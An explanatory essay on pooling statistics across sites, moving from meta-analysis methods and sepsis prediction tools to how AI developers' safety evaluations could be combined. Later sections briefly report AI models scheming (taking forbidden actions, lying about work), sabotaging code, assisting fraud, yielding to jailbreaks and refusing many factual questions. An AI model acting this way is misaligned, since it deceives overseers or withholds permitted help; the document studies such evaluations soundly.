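Under a common-effect model, the recipient adds the log-likelihoods from all sites and finds the effect size at which the total is highest. Independent likelihoods multiply, so their logarithms add. The total is the same as an analysis of all the records would produce if it allowed each site its own underlying event rate. The recipient can also use the same curves in a random-effects model, for which Schuemie and colleagues give tau a prior distribution that favours values below 1 on the log scale.

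They tested the approach on simulated data, running 1,000 simulations for each of 540 combinations of settings under the common-effect model and 216 under the random-effects model. The normal approximation became more biased as the treatment groups became more unequal in size, and its intervals missed the true value more often as the number of sites grew. With the grid, the average bias was zero to three decimal places, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 95.2% of the time under the common-effect model and 94.8% under the random-effects model. The three-number formula was nearly as good, with an average bias of 0.013 on the log scale in the common-effect simulations.

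The researchers also had direct access to four real databases, so they could compare each method with an analysis of the combined records. In a comparison of liver injury between two antidepressants, the combined records gave a hazard ratio of 1.59 (interval 0.91 to 2.70) for amitriptyline relative to citalopram. The traditional common-effect meta-analysis gave 1.77 (1.01 to 3.11), which made the extra risk from amitriptyline appear statistically significant only because of the normal approximation. The grid gave 1.59 again (0.91 to 2.69).

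The traditional random-effects analysis estimated tau as zero, so it gave the same estimate (1.77) and interval as the common-effect analysis. A Bayesian random-effects analysis of the combined records gave 1.45 (0.69 to 3.00), and the grid again came close, at 1.43 (0.67 to 2.94).

For a simple success rate, AI developers wouldn't need grids or formulas. If a model succeeds k times in n independent attempts, each with the same success rate p, the likelihood is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Anyone who knows k and n can draw the entire curve, and under those assumptions the transcripts contain no further information about p. More elaborate curves become useful when developers adjust a comparison for other variables, such as the experience of the people in a trial.

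### One-shot algorithms

Grids take much longer to compute when a model has several unknown quantities. In *Enabling the analysis of patient-level data across jurisdictions for research use*, Harmon, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a grid with four unknowns: an intercept and the effects of high blood pressure, sex and age on chronic kidney disease. Each of five Canadian regions calculated the likelihood at about 61 million combinations of values. This took roughly 6.5 hours per region, or 32.5 hours in total, compared with 0.4 seconds for a meta-analysis of the blood pressure effect.

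One-shot distributed algorithms need far fewer numbers and only one cycle of communication. *ODACH* (Luo, Duan and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the Cox model. Each site first sends an ordinary estimate and its variance to a lead site, which averages the estimates and sends the average back as a starting value. Each site then calculates the slopes and curvatures of its own log-likelihood at that value and returns them. For a model with four unknowns, each site returns 4 slopes and 10 distinct curvatures.

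The lead site has full access to its own patients' records, so it knows its own log-likelihood L₁ at every point. It corrects L₁ to stand in for the curve it can't see. With a single unknown β and a starting value β₀, the corrected curve is

L₁(β) + (g − g₁)β + ½(h − h₁)(β − β₀)²,

where g and h are the slope and curvature averaged over all sites, and g₁ and h₁ are the lead site's own. At β₀ the corrected curve has exactly the slope and curvature of the combined data. Further away, it borrows its lopsidedness from the lead site. This works best if the lead site's data resemble everyone else's, and Luo and colleagues recommend giving the role to the largest site.

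The simulation spread 5,000 patients evenly over 10 sites. When 1% of patients had the event, meta-analysis differed from an analysis of the combined records by about 11% on average, while the one-shot estimate had negligible bias.

In *Advancing Interpretable Regression Analysis for Binary Data*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2024) developed a related algorithm for rare yes-or-no outcomes and tested it on the records of 184,501 children at eight medical centres. For all five conditions they examined after a positive COVID-19 test, the algorithm came closer than meta-analysis to the result from the combined records. In simulations, the two methods performed about equally well when 12% of patients had the outcome, but meta-analysis performed worse when only 0.7% did.

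Edmondson, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *An efficient and accurate distributed learning algorithm*, tested an algorithm for counts that are mostly zero, such as hospital admissions per patient. In simulations, its bias was below 0.1%, compared with up to 12.7% for meta-analysis. The match was less close on real records, where 18 of the 20 effects estimated in two applications were within 10% of the combined analysis.

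Hospitals can sometimes use summaries to reproduce exactly the results of an analysis of their pooled patient records. *A Simple Cox Approach to Estimating Risk Ratios Without Sharing Individual-Level Data* (Shu, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which each site sends eight quantities, once, and the risk ratio and confidence interval are the same as those from an analysis of all the individual records. The paper applies the method to COVID-19 data in Sentinel, the US Food and Drug Administration's network for monitoring the safety of medical products.

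Iterative methods are also meant to give the exact answer. Sites exchange slopes and curvatures over many rounds until the estimate stops changing. However, *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* notes that several iterative versions of the Cox model require sites to share the times of individual events, which could disclose information about patients.

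### How close did they come to fully pooled records?

This table gives one result from each of three studies that could check pooled results against the full patient records. All the figures are ratios, so 1 means no effect.

| Study | Question | Frequency of outcome | All records combined | Ordinary meta-analysis | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuemie and colleagues | Amitriptyline and liver injury | Very few events | 1.59 | 1.77 | 1.59 (grid) |
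| Luo and colleagues | History of pain and opioid use disorder | Under 1% | 1.74 | 3.00 | 1.63 (one-shot) |
| Harmon and colleagues | High blood pressure and kidney disease | 15% | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.29 (four-way grid) |

Meta-analysis performed worst in the opioid study, which had 14,015 patients at five sites in Florida. It exaggerated the effect and made the result look statistically significant (p = 0.001), although the result from the combined records was not (p = 0.061). The one-shot estimate was somewhat too low but led to the same conclusion as the combined records.

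When events are plentiful, meta-analysis does almost as well as far more demanding methods. In the Canadian study, with 42,341 patients and 6,148 cases of kidney disease, it was off by 4.09% on the log scale, compared with 1.34% for the grid method. Both errors are much smaller than the statistical uncertainty in the result.

In *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression*, Saciuk, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared an iterative method with a central analysis of 7,272 Israeli patients. The estimated effects differed by less than 0.01 on average, and the confidence intervals overlapped by 99.1%. The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers split a single health system into two regions, so both regions recorded their data in the same way.

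Even so, the two models differed in one of their 24 predictors and in how often they missed poorer patients. The central model included socioeconomic status, while the federated model included age instead. Among patients whose depression resisted treatment, the central model's miss rate was 13.3 percentage points higher for poorer patients than for middle-income ones. The federated model's was 0.9 points lower. The swapped predictor probably explains this difference, which a comparison limited to the shared predictors would not have revealed.

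Matching the combined records closely is also useful only if the combined analysis suits the question. The Canadian analysis assumed that high blood pressure has the same effect in every region, although I-squared was 80% and the regional odds ratios ran from 1.18 in Ontario to 1.76 in British Columbia. Ontario had more than half of the patients and dominated the result. Applying the DerSimonian-Laird method to the five published regional estimates gives a tau of 0.16 and an odds ratio of 1.46 for the average region. Switching from a common-effect to a random-effects model therefore raises the odds ratio from about 1.3 to about 1.5, a much larger change than the 0.01 difference between meta-analysis and a 32-hour grid search.

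The one-shot methods of Luo, Tong and their colleagues share this limitation because they assume the effect is the same everywhere, even where they allow patients or baseline rates to differ. A regulator therefore couldn't use them to measure how much AI developers vary. Schuemie and colleagues' method can measure this variation because it combines the sites' curves in a random-effects model.

### A dangerous capability that nobody has observed

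Suppose a developer's model fails all 50 independent attempts at a dangerous task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 5.8%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time, so 5.8% is the one-sided 95% upper bound on p.

Suppose five developers each report 0 successes in 50 attempts. If all five models share one success rate, the pooled result is 0 in 250, and solving (1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 1.2%. Every model then appears almost five times safer than it did from its own 50 attempts.

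For an individual model, that conclusion depends entirely on the shared rate. If the rates are p₁ to p₅, the chance that nobody sees a success is

(1 − p₁)⁵⁰ × (1 − p₂)⁵⁰ × (1 − p₃)⁵⁰ × (1 − p₄)⁵⁰ × (1 − p₅)⁵⁰.

The probability of seeing no successes in 250 attempts, 50 per model, is 5% if all five models succeed 1.2% of the time. It is also 5% if four models can never succeed and the fifth succeeds 5.8% of the time, so the data can't distinguish these two cases. The 1.2% is a valid upper bound on the average of the five rates, whether or not they differ. The bound for any one model is still 5.8%, the same as before pooling, because 200 failures from four incapable models give no information about the fifth.

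If one model succeeds on 5% of attempts and the others never succeed, there is about an 8% chance that all five developers will report zero successes. Anyone who then applied the pooled bound to the capable model would conclude that its success rate is less than a quarter of the true figure.

The results are even weaker evidence about a sixth developer. Suppose the five developers are a random sample, and any model with the capability would reliably reveal it within 50 attempts. If 45% of developers had such a model, all five results would still be negative about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). Five negative results therefore rule out only rates above about 45%, at 95% confidence. More attempts by the same five developers would not lower that limit.

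A random-effects model doesn't solve the problem by itself, because when every site reports zero, the data contain almost no information about how much the rates differ. Any bound for a single model then depends heavily on the prior for tau. OHDSI's default prior puts about 95% of its weight on tau values below 1 on the log scale. At a tau of 1, a site one standard deviation above the average has 2.7 times the typical value. This prior may be reasonable for the relative effect of a drug in different hospitals, but it is much harder to defend for the success rates of AI models, where one developer may have trained its model extensively on hacking and another may have filtered such material out.

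Developers would help most by reporting exact counts, including zeros. If they reported a zero as "fewer than 5 in 50", as hospitals do to hide small counts, the upper bound for a single model would rise from 5.8% to about 17%, because the hidden count could be 4. Hospitals hide small counts to protect patients, a reason that doesn't apply to AI models.

A zero can also mean that the measurement failed. Harmon and colleagues left out Quebec because its database contained no recorded cases of kidney disease, although 15% of the patients elsewhere had it. The cases in Quebec probably went unrecorded. Refusals can have the same effect in an AI evaluation, as when agents declined to carry out key steps of the Cybench hacking exercises. The bounds above assume that the model tried to succeed in all 50 attempts. Under the same assumption, a developer needs about 250 failed attempts by its own model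 to show that the model's success rate is below 1.2%.

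## How much does an AI tool's accuracy vary between hospitals?

Medical researchers have also applied random-effects models to AI tools, and the results show that a tool's average accuracy across hospitals is a poor guide to its accuracy at the next one. The main example is software that predicts sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use this software to monitor patients' records and alert staff when someone seems likely to develop sepsis.

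Researchers usually measure such a tool's accuracy by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also called the C statistic. The AUROC is the probability that the tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. For example, if two patients with sepsis have scores of 80 and 30, and three without it have scores of 50, 20 and 10, there are six possible pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. The tool ranks five of them correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

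AUROC measures only how well a tool ranks patients by risk, so a tool can have a high AUROC and still estimate every patient's risk at twice what it should be. This fault is called poor calibration.

### Thirty-four reports on different tools

*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 reports and found an average AUROC of 0.913, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933. The prediction interval ran from 0.660 to 0.983. Given pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, a tool at the top of that range misranks about 2 in 100, and a tool at the bottom misranks 34.

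I-squared was 99.98%, but this means little when the studies average about 175,000 patients. Tau, the standard deviation between settings, was 0.82 on the log-odds scale, which the researchers used to keep every interval between 0 and 1. A setting one standard deviation below the average would have an AUROC of about 0.82, and a setting one standard deviation above it would have an AUROC of about 0.96.

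Lee and colleagues declined to treat 0.913 as generally applicable because the reports differed widely. They covered intensive care units, emergency departments and general wards. The share of patients with sepsis ranged from 0.15% to 50%, and the tools made their predictions between 1 and 48 hours ahead. Most reports tested a tool on old records from the place that had developed it, which is weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. When a report described several models, the reviewers used its main or best-performing one, which probably raised the average.

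The reports weren't independent either, since nine of them used the same public collection of intensive care records, MIMIC-III. Keeping only one report from each family of public datasets left 22 reports, with an average of 0.923 and a prediction interval of 0.683 to 0.985, so reusing datasets explains little of the spread.

Grouping the reports by how far ahead the tools predicted explained little of the variation in accuracy. The average was 0.894 for predictions up to four hours ahead and 0.926 for longer ones, with heavily overlapping intervals. The researchers had not planned the four-hour cut-off in advance. The timing was unclear in four other reports, and the prediction interval for those ran from 0.183, far worse than guessing, to 0.994.

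The review *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* found a lower average of 0.794 and an I-squared of 96%. It also cautions against assuming that the average applies everywhere.

### One tool at many hospitals

Tau in the 34 reports mixes differences between hospitals with differences between tools. Testing one tool at several hospitals removes the second kind.

Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many US hospitals, released its first sepsis prediction model in 2018. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction*, tested it at nine hospitals in one network. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained each hospital's results. The AUROCs ranged from 0.54, barely better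 than guessing, to 0.72, all below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported from three sites. In other outside tests of the same model, AUROCs had ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. All four used the same definition of sepsis, and each analysed its own records without sharing patient data with the others.

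| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. Each AUROC has a confidence interval of only about 0.01 either way, so sampling error can't explain the gap between 0.82 and 0.92. Wong and colleagues did not pool the four results, but a random-effects calculation on the log-odds scale gives an average of about 0.88, with a Hartung-Knapp interval of 0.79 to 0.93 and a prediction interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Four sites are enough to show that accuracy varies, but too few to predict accuracy at a fifth with much precision.

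Even the ranking of the sites depends on the scoring rule. The AUROCs in the table count each encounter once. The researchers also scored every 15-minute prediction separately, based on whether sepsis followed at any point in the hospital stay. With this method, Emory's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.76 and Oregon's from 0.85 to 0.79, which put Oregon ahead.

On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was about 0.30 across the nine hospitals and 0.42 across the four health systems, compared with 0.82 across the 34 reports. Squaring these figures suggests that one tool's variation between hospitals accounts for between a seventh and a quarter of the variance across the reports. This estimate is rough, partly because nine hospitals in one network are probably more alike than hospitals in general. A pooled analysis of AI developers would resemble the 34 reports, since each developer would be testing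 its own model.

Sepsis Watch, a different tool, is an apparent counterexample. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, found AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960 at four sites and described this as little variation. The range is about half as wide as the one Wong and colleagues found. But the share of misranked pairs still more than doubles between the best site and the worst, from 4.0% to 9.4%. For Epic's second version, it also roughly doubles, from 8% to 18%. Sepsis Watch is therefore more consistent when sites are compared by the difference in AUROC, but not when they are compared by the ratio of their misranked shares.

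In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) tested how well models trained at one hospital perform at others. The models predicted death in hospital, not sepsis. The dataset covered 70,126 intensive care stays at 179 US hospitals, but the hospital-to-hospital comparison included only the ten hospitals with the most stays. They trained the same type of model at each of the ten and tested it at the others. The middle half of the resulting AUROCs lay between about 0.78 and 0.83.

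The median loss compared with the home hospital was only 0.018, but models from the largest hospital lost a median of 0.087, and some models from elsewhere did better at other hospitals than at their own. When the researchers trained models on whole regions of the country, the median loss almost disappeared. Those models also had about three times as much training data, so the mixture of hospitals may not fully explain the improvement.

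### Which hospitals get worse results?

At the nine hospitals, Epic's first model performed worse where more patients had sepsis, several illnesses or cancer, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because signs of sepsis are harder to distinguish from other symptoms in very sick patients.

Meta-regression builds a feature like this into the random-effects model. The true values no longer vary around a single mean μ but around a line:

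θᵢ ~ N(β₀ + β₁xᵢ, τ²).

Here xᵢ is the value of the feature at site i, such as its sepsis rate, and β₁ is the expected change in AUROC when the feature rises by one unit. Tau now measures only the differences between sites that the feature does not explain.

The figures Patel and colleagues published are enough to try this. Sampling errors are tiny compared with the differences between hospitals, so all nine hospitals get almost equal weight, and an ordinary straight-line fit gives nearly the same result as the full model.

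| Hospital | Sepsis rate | AUROC | AUROC predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The AUROC falls by about 0.019 for each percentage point increase in a hospital's sepsis rate. Accounting for this rate reduces tau from 0.069 to 0.044 on the AUROC scale, so it explains nearly 60% of the variance between hospitals. The prediction interval for a tenth hospital is 0.48 to 0.83 without its sepsis rate, 0.58 to 0.82 if the rate is 5%, and 0.44 to 0.70 if the rate is 12%.

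But most of this result comes from hospitals A and B. Without them, the slope shrinks to about −0.006, and the sepsis rate explains only 4% of the variation among the other seven. The tool may have done badly there because of their sepsis rates or something else they have in common. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, notes that places where an outcome is much more common may also have a different mix of patients. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of sepsis, other illnesses and cancer.

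The second version raises the same difficulty. Wong and colleagues found that it performed worse at Michigan and Oregon, whose data came only from large referral centres with complex patients, and better where sepsis began earlier and more often in the emergency department. Yet Oregon had more sepsis and a higher AUROC than Michigan. The tool needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, and the sites also differed in how quickly they ran one. The analysis therefore left out 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. A regression on only four sites couldn't separate this many possible explanations.

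Meta-regression is more informative with larger datasets. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) examined QRISK2, a tool that predicts heart disease and strokes, at 364 British general practices. Its average AUROC was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833 and a prediction interval of 0.76 to 0.88. The AUROC was lower in practices with older patients and more smokers. Riley and colleagues advise researchers to specify in advance which features they will examine, because searching through many features can easily turn up a chance association.

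A tool's AUROC can fall even if it judges individual patients as well as before. If everyone at a practice is old and at high risk, their scores will be close together and harder to rank, even if each score is right. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike.

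A tool can also rely on features of a hospital that have nothing to do with disease. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients of similar age, sex and other personal characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52. The model had apparently learned which scanners and orders were associated with fractures, and those associations could be useless at another hospital.

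### What a new hospital should do

A hospital considering an unfamiliar sepsis tool should plan for an AUROC anywhere from 0.66 to 0.98, the prediction interval from the 34 reports, rather than the pooled estimate of 0.913. Even that range assumes the tool and the hospital are exchangeable with those in the reports. Singh and colleagues found that the statistical difference between two hospitals' data correlated only weakly with the loss of accuracy, so similar patients are not a good reason to skip a local test.

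Van Calster and colleagues recommend testing a tool locally before using it, and cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer group. In the study by Wong and colleagues, 3.3% of encounters overall involved sepsis. At that rate, 100 cases would require about 3,000 encounters, which MetroHealth would need about three weeks to collect. If the tool had an AUROC of 0.85 in that test, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.80 to 0.90, far narrower than the prediction interval. Similarly, a regulator would learn much more about a new AI developer's model from a modest test of that model than from a precise average of other developers' results.

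The hospital also needs local data to decide when the tool should raise an alert. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to flag every patient who scored 14 or higher, while Emory only had to flag those who scored 37 or higher. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases. Patel and colleagues suggest first running a tool with its scores hidden from staff. The four health systems couldn't do this with Epic's second version because they depended on the alerts for patient care. Alerts may prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that are part of the definition of sepsis, so the tool may have looked more accurate than it was.

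Adjusting a tool to local records may help, but it doesn't replace the test. All four systems had tuned Epic's model on their own past patients, and its AUROC still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Simple adjustments can work very well for calibration. Riley and colleagues describe a breast cancer model tested in eight countries. When researchers re-estimated only the baseline death rate in each country, the prediction interval for the calibration slope (ideally 1) narrowed from 0.41–1.58 to 0.93–1.08.

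A hospital has to repeat these checks, because a tool can become inaccurate without any change in its AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. Between 2001 and 2011 in Britain and Ireland, the death rate it predicted rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its AUROC showed no steady decline over that period.

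## Which AI safety results measure the same thing?

A pooled mean is useful only if it is clear what it averages. The 34 sepsis reports covered different tools and wards, but every tool predicted the same illness. AI developers' safety results can differ in the model, the tasks and the test procedure at once, so it matters a lot which developer tested what.

### What the average would mean

| Who tests what | What the pooled mean denotes | What tau measures |
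|---|---|---|
| Several sites test one model on the same tasks | The model's success rate under a typical site's procedure | Differences between the sites' procedures |
| Each developer measures the same contrast on its own model, such as with and without a safeguard | The safeguard's average effect | How much the effect varies between developers |
| Each developer tests its own model on shared tasks | The average success rate of the developers' models | Differences between models, plus any in procedure |
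| Each developer tests its own model on its own tasks | The average score on tests that developers chose for themselves | Differences between models, tasks and procedures, mixed together |

When several sites test one model, as some government institutes have done, their results should differ only by sampling error, but they often differ by more. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7% on the multiple-choice test MMLU with one harness (the software that runs and scores a test) and 48.8% with another. The mean, about 56%, describes neither procedure, and it would be better to find out why the two harnesses give different scores. Tau, the standard deviation between sites, is more useful here than the mean. If competent testers typically differ by 10 percentage points, a single tester's result is uncertain by about 10 points, even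 if its reported standard error is 2.

Evaluations that measure a contrast between two conditions most resemble medical trials. Suppose one developer's model complies with 40% of harmful requests without a safeguard and 10% with it, while another's complies with 8% and 2%. The first developer may have used more persuasive requests, so the raw rates are weak evidence of which model is safer. But both safeguards cut compliance by three quarters, a risk ratio of 0.25. Averaging such ratios estimates how much this kind of safeguard helps, which a regulator might well want to know. Trials that compare people with and without AI assistance have the same structure.

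A contrast also cancels some grading errors. If a grader misses half of all harmful answers, both rates halve and the ratio stays at 0.25. False alarms don't cancel, so a grader that wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers would turn the two ratios into 0.34 and 0.55, and a random-effects model would include that gap in its estimate of real differences between developers. The developers also need to mean roughly the same thing by "safeguard", because a filter that blocks outputs and an extra round of safety training are different interventions.

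Pooling success rates from different models on shared tasks is more contentious. The argument for it is that the public is exposed to all of these models, and a regulator may want to know whether a behaviour such as lying about unfinished work is common across the industry or specific to one developer. The regulator can judge this from the mean and tau together. If the same developers repeat the same tasks every year, the mean also shows whether the industry is improving, and the regulator can compare a newcomer's first result with the prediction interval.

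However, nobody uses the average model. Suppose four models succeed at a hacking task 2% of the time and a fifth succeeds 42% of the time. The mean is 10%, but an attacker can pick the fifth model and get 42%. If the fifth model accounts for only 1% of all use, the success rate across all use is 2.4%. I find it hard to think of a decision for which 10% is the right number. Only a handful of companies build the strongest models, so a regulator could collect a result from each and publish the list, which weakens the case for pooling. I think the list and tau are worth publishing, while the mean is mainly a baseline for tracking change.

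Developers' tests of their own models make up most of the available evidence, which is the best argument for pooling them. Anyone who doesn't pool them will probably still form an impression from the same numbers, but without a stated uncertainty. The sepsis review is a precedent for pooling such mixed results. If each developer drew its tasks at random from one agreed domain, differences in difficulty would simply add to tau.

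But developers choose their tasks deliberately, partly based on their own models' scores. OpenAI (2025) explains that it keeps making its tests harder and stops using any that models pass perfectly. If every developer replaced a test once its model failed less than 5% of the time, the pooled failure rate would never stay below 5%, even if every model kept improving. If each developer reports only one total, no analysis can show whether a tau of 20 points comes from differences between the models or between the tasks.

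This last kind of mean is therefore not useful. Each developer could still run an old model and a new one on the same private tests and report the ratio of their failure rates. The average ratio would show how quickly developers are reducing a behaviour, although a test built from the old model's failures would exaggerate the improvement.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

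In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI published results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside results for four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. These models are now old, but the exchange shows many ways in which the same test can fail to measure the same thing.

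One set of tests asked factual questions without letting the models search the web. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models nearly always attempted an answer on SimpleQA, a test with short questions. But o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers on SimpleQA.

The way refusals are counted can change how two models compare. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions and are right half the time when they answer. Model A refuses 70, gets 15 right and gets 15 wrong. Model B refuses 10, gets 45 right and gets 45 wrong. Model A makes a third as many errors per question, but the two models have the same error rate per answer given, and Model B gives three times as many correct answers.

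OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research also built 13 scenarios to test for scheming, in which a model takes a forbidden action or lies about what it did. In one, an agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that using it would give a much better result. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model, averaged the scheming rates, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

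That similarity is hard to interpret, because OpenAI developed almost all the scenarios by looking for ones that its own smaller reasoning models would fail. If two models each failed a random tenth of all possible scenarios, independently of each other, a test containing only the first model's failures would give it a failure rate of 100% and the other about 10%. The selection in OpenAI's test was less extreme, since o3-mini, the main model OpenAI used to develop it, was not among the six compared. But if the OpenAI models in the comparison shared some of o3-mini's weaknesses, the test made them look worse relative to Claude than a neutral test would have.

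A third test combined 60 forbidden questions with about 20 jailbreak techniques. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the automated grader, which tended to mistake tactful redirection for compliance and did so more often with the Claude models.

Such errors can have a large effect. Suppose two models both give harmful answers 5% of the time, and a grader catches all of those but also flags 2% of one model's harmless answers and 10% of the other's. The measured rates would be 6.9% and 14.5%. Using the same grader for both models would not prevent this gap.

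Readers can compare the six models within OpenAI's report, with these cautions, because they all faced the same tasks. Pooling OpenAI's results with Anthropic's would require a quantity that both companies estimated. OpenAI tested responses to conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, factual errors and scheming. Anthropic's tests included cooperation with misuse, whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". Even with a shared measure, there would have been only two sites to pool. With two sites, the prediction interval formula has zero degrees of freedom and produces no interval, and the Hartung-Knapp method multiplies the standard error by 12.7 to calculate a 95% confidence interval.

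OpenAI and Anthropic broadly agreed that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were more open to misuse, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. Because the companies used different sets of tests, their agreement is decent evidence even without a pooled estimate.

No second exchange seems to have appeared as of December 2026, although The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September that one was close. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A single team, including researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, published these as case studies, so they provide no separate estimates to combine. If OpenAI and Anthropic repeat their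 exchange, they could make it far more useful for pooling by adding a small common set of tasks that both companies run on every model.

### What has to match, and what developers can just record

Sites that test one model need exactly the same version, which the name alone may not guarantee. NAAIMES warns that hosting providers can serve the same model with different context lengths (how much text it can take in at once) or with its weights stored less precisely, which may change what it can do. When developers test their own models, the versions differ by design, and the developers need to record the version, the date, the provider and whether safeguards were active.

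Developers that run the same tasks should also use the same tools and token budgets. The gain from a larger budget in the UK test mentioned earlier could easily exceed a real difference between two models. Developers that can't agree on a budget could report success rates at several, such as 1, 10 and 100 million tokens, so that the recipient can compare results at a budget they have in common.

Differences in the number of attempts are easy to adjust for if developers share per-task counts, but sometimes impossible to adjust for otherwise. If a developer reports only that its model solved 83% of tasks at least once in five attempts, the success rate on a single attempt could be 30%, as in the earlier example, or 83%, if the model solves the same tasks every time.

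Graders should be identical too, but each site also needs to check its grader against human judgements on a sample of its own model's answers. With the resulting error rates, the recipient can correct the estimate:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate)/(1 − false alarm rate − miss rate).

Here the false alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that the grader flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful answers that it passes. In the jailbreak example, (0.145 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10 − 0) gives the true 5%. The correction adds uncertainty because each site estimates the error rates from a limited sample.

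Each site needs to count refusals separately from successes and other failures so that the recipient can apply one scoring rule to every site. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a failure. In one of OpenAI's tests, the models were told to speak only in poems, and a simulated user then described a possible peanut allergy emergency. All the models dropped the poetry and gave direct advice. This counted as a failure under the scoring rule, though OpenAI considered it the right behaviour.

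### The same procedure or the best effort?

Using the same procedure for every model is not always a fair test, because a prompt that suits one model may reveal very little about another. NAAIMES recommends always scoring outputs in the same way, but accepts that testers may generate them differently if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

OpenAI tested models by telling them to act as maths tutors and then trying to talk them into giving away the answers. Its own models accept a "developer message", a separate channel for instructions, in addition to the system message. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI used only system messages for the main comparison. When it added the developer message, o3's score rose above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75. Using only system messages made the comparison more direct, but it understated how well OpenAI's models could resist when a customer used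 all the available controls.

The software around an agent can also make results hard to compare. Batzner and colleagues examined CORE-Bench Hard results for Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, each run with two agent programs. Switching programs substantially raised one version's accuracy and lowered the other's, so using the same program for both would have favored one of them.

If each site finds its own best setup, the result depends partly on the site's skill and effort. Developers know their own models best, but they have little incentive to search hard for a dangerous capability that would oblige them to add safeguards. Searching can also inflate scores. If a developer tries ten prompts on 40 tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 30%, the best score will average about 41% if the scores vary independently, and somewhat less if they tend to rise and fall together.

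To avoid this, NAAIMES advises evaluators to choose prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results on another. Its rule of thumb is to reserve 20–30% of the tasks for the final test. With 40 tasks, the final test would have only 8 to 12, and at a 30% success rate the standard error would grow from about 7 percentage points to between 13 and 16. Best-effort testing therefore needs many more tasks to reach the same precision.

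Developers could report one result from a fixed procedure and another from their best effort within an agreed token budget and number of prompts tried. Analysts should pool the two kinds separately. Fixed-procedure results are better for tracking change and comparing developers. Best-effort results are more useful for judging what a determined attacker could achieve, though even these may underestimate it.

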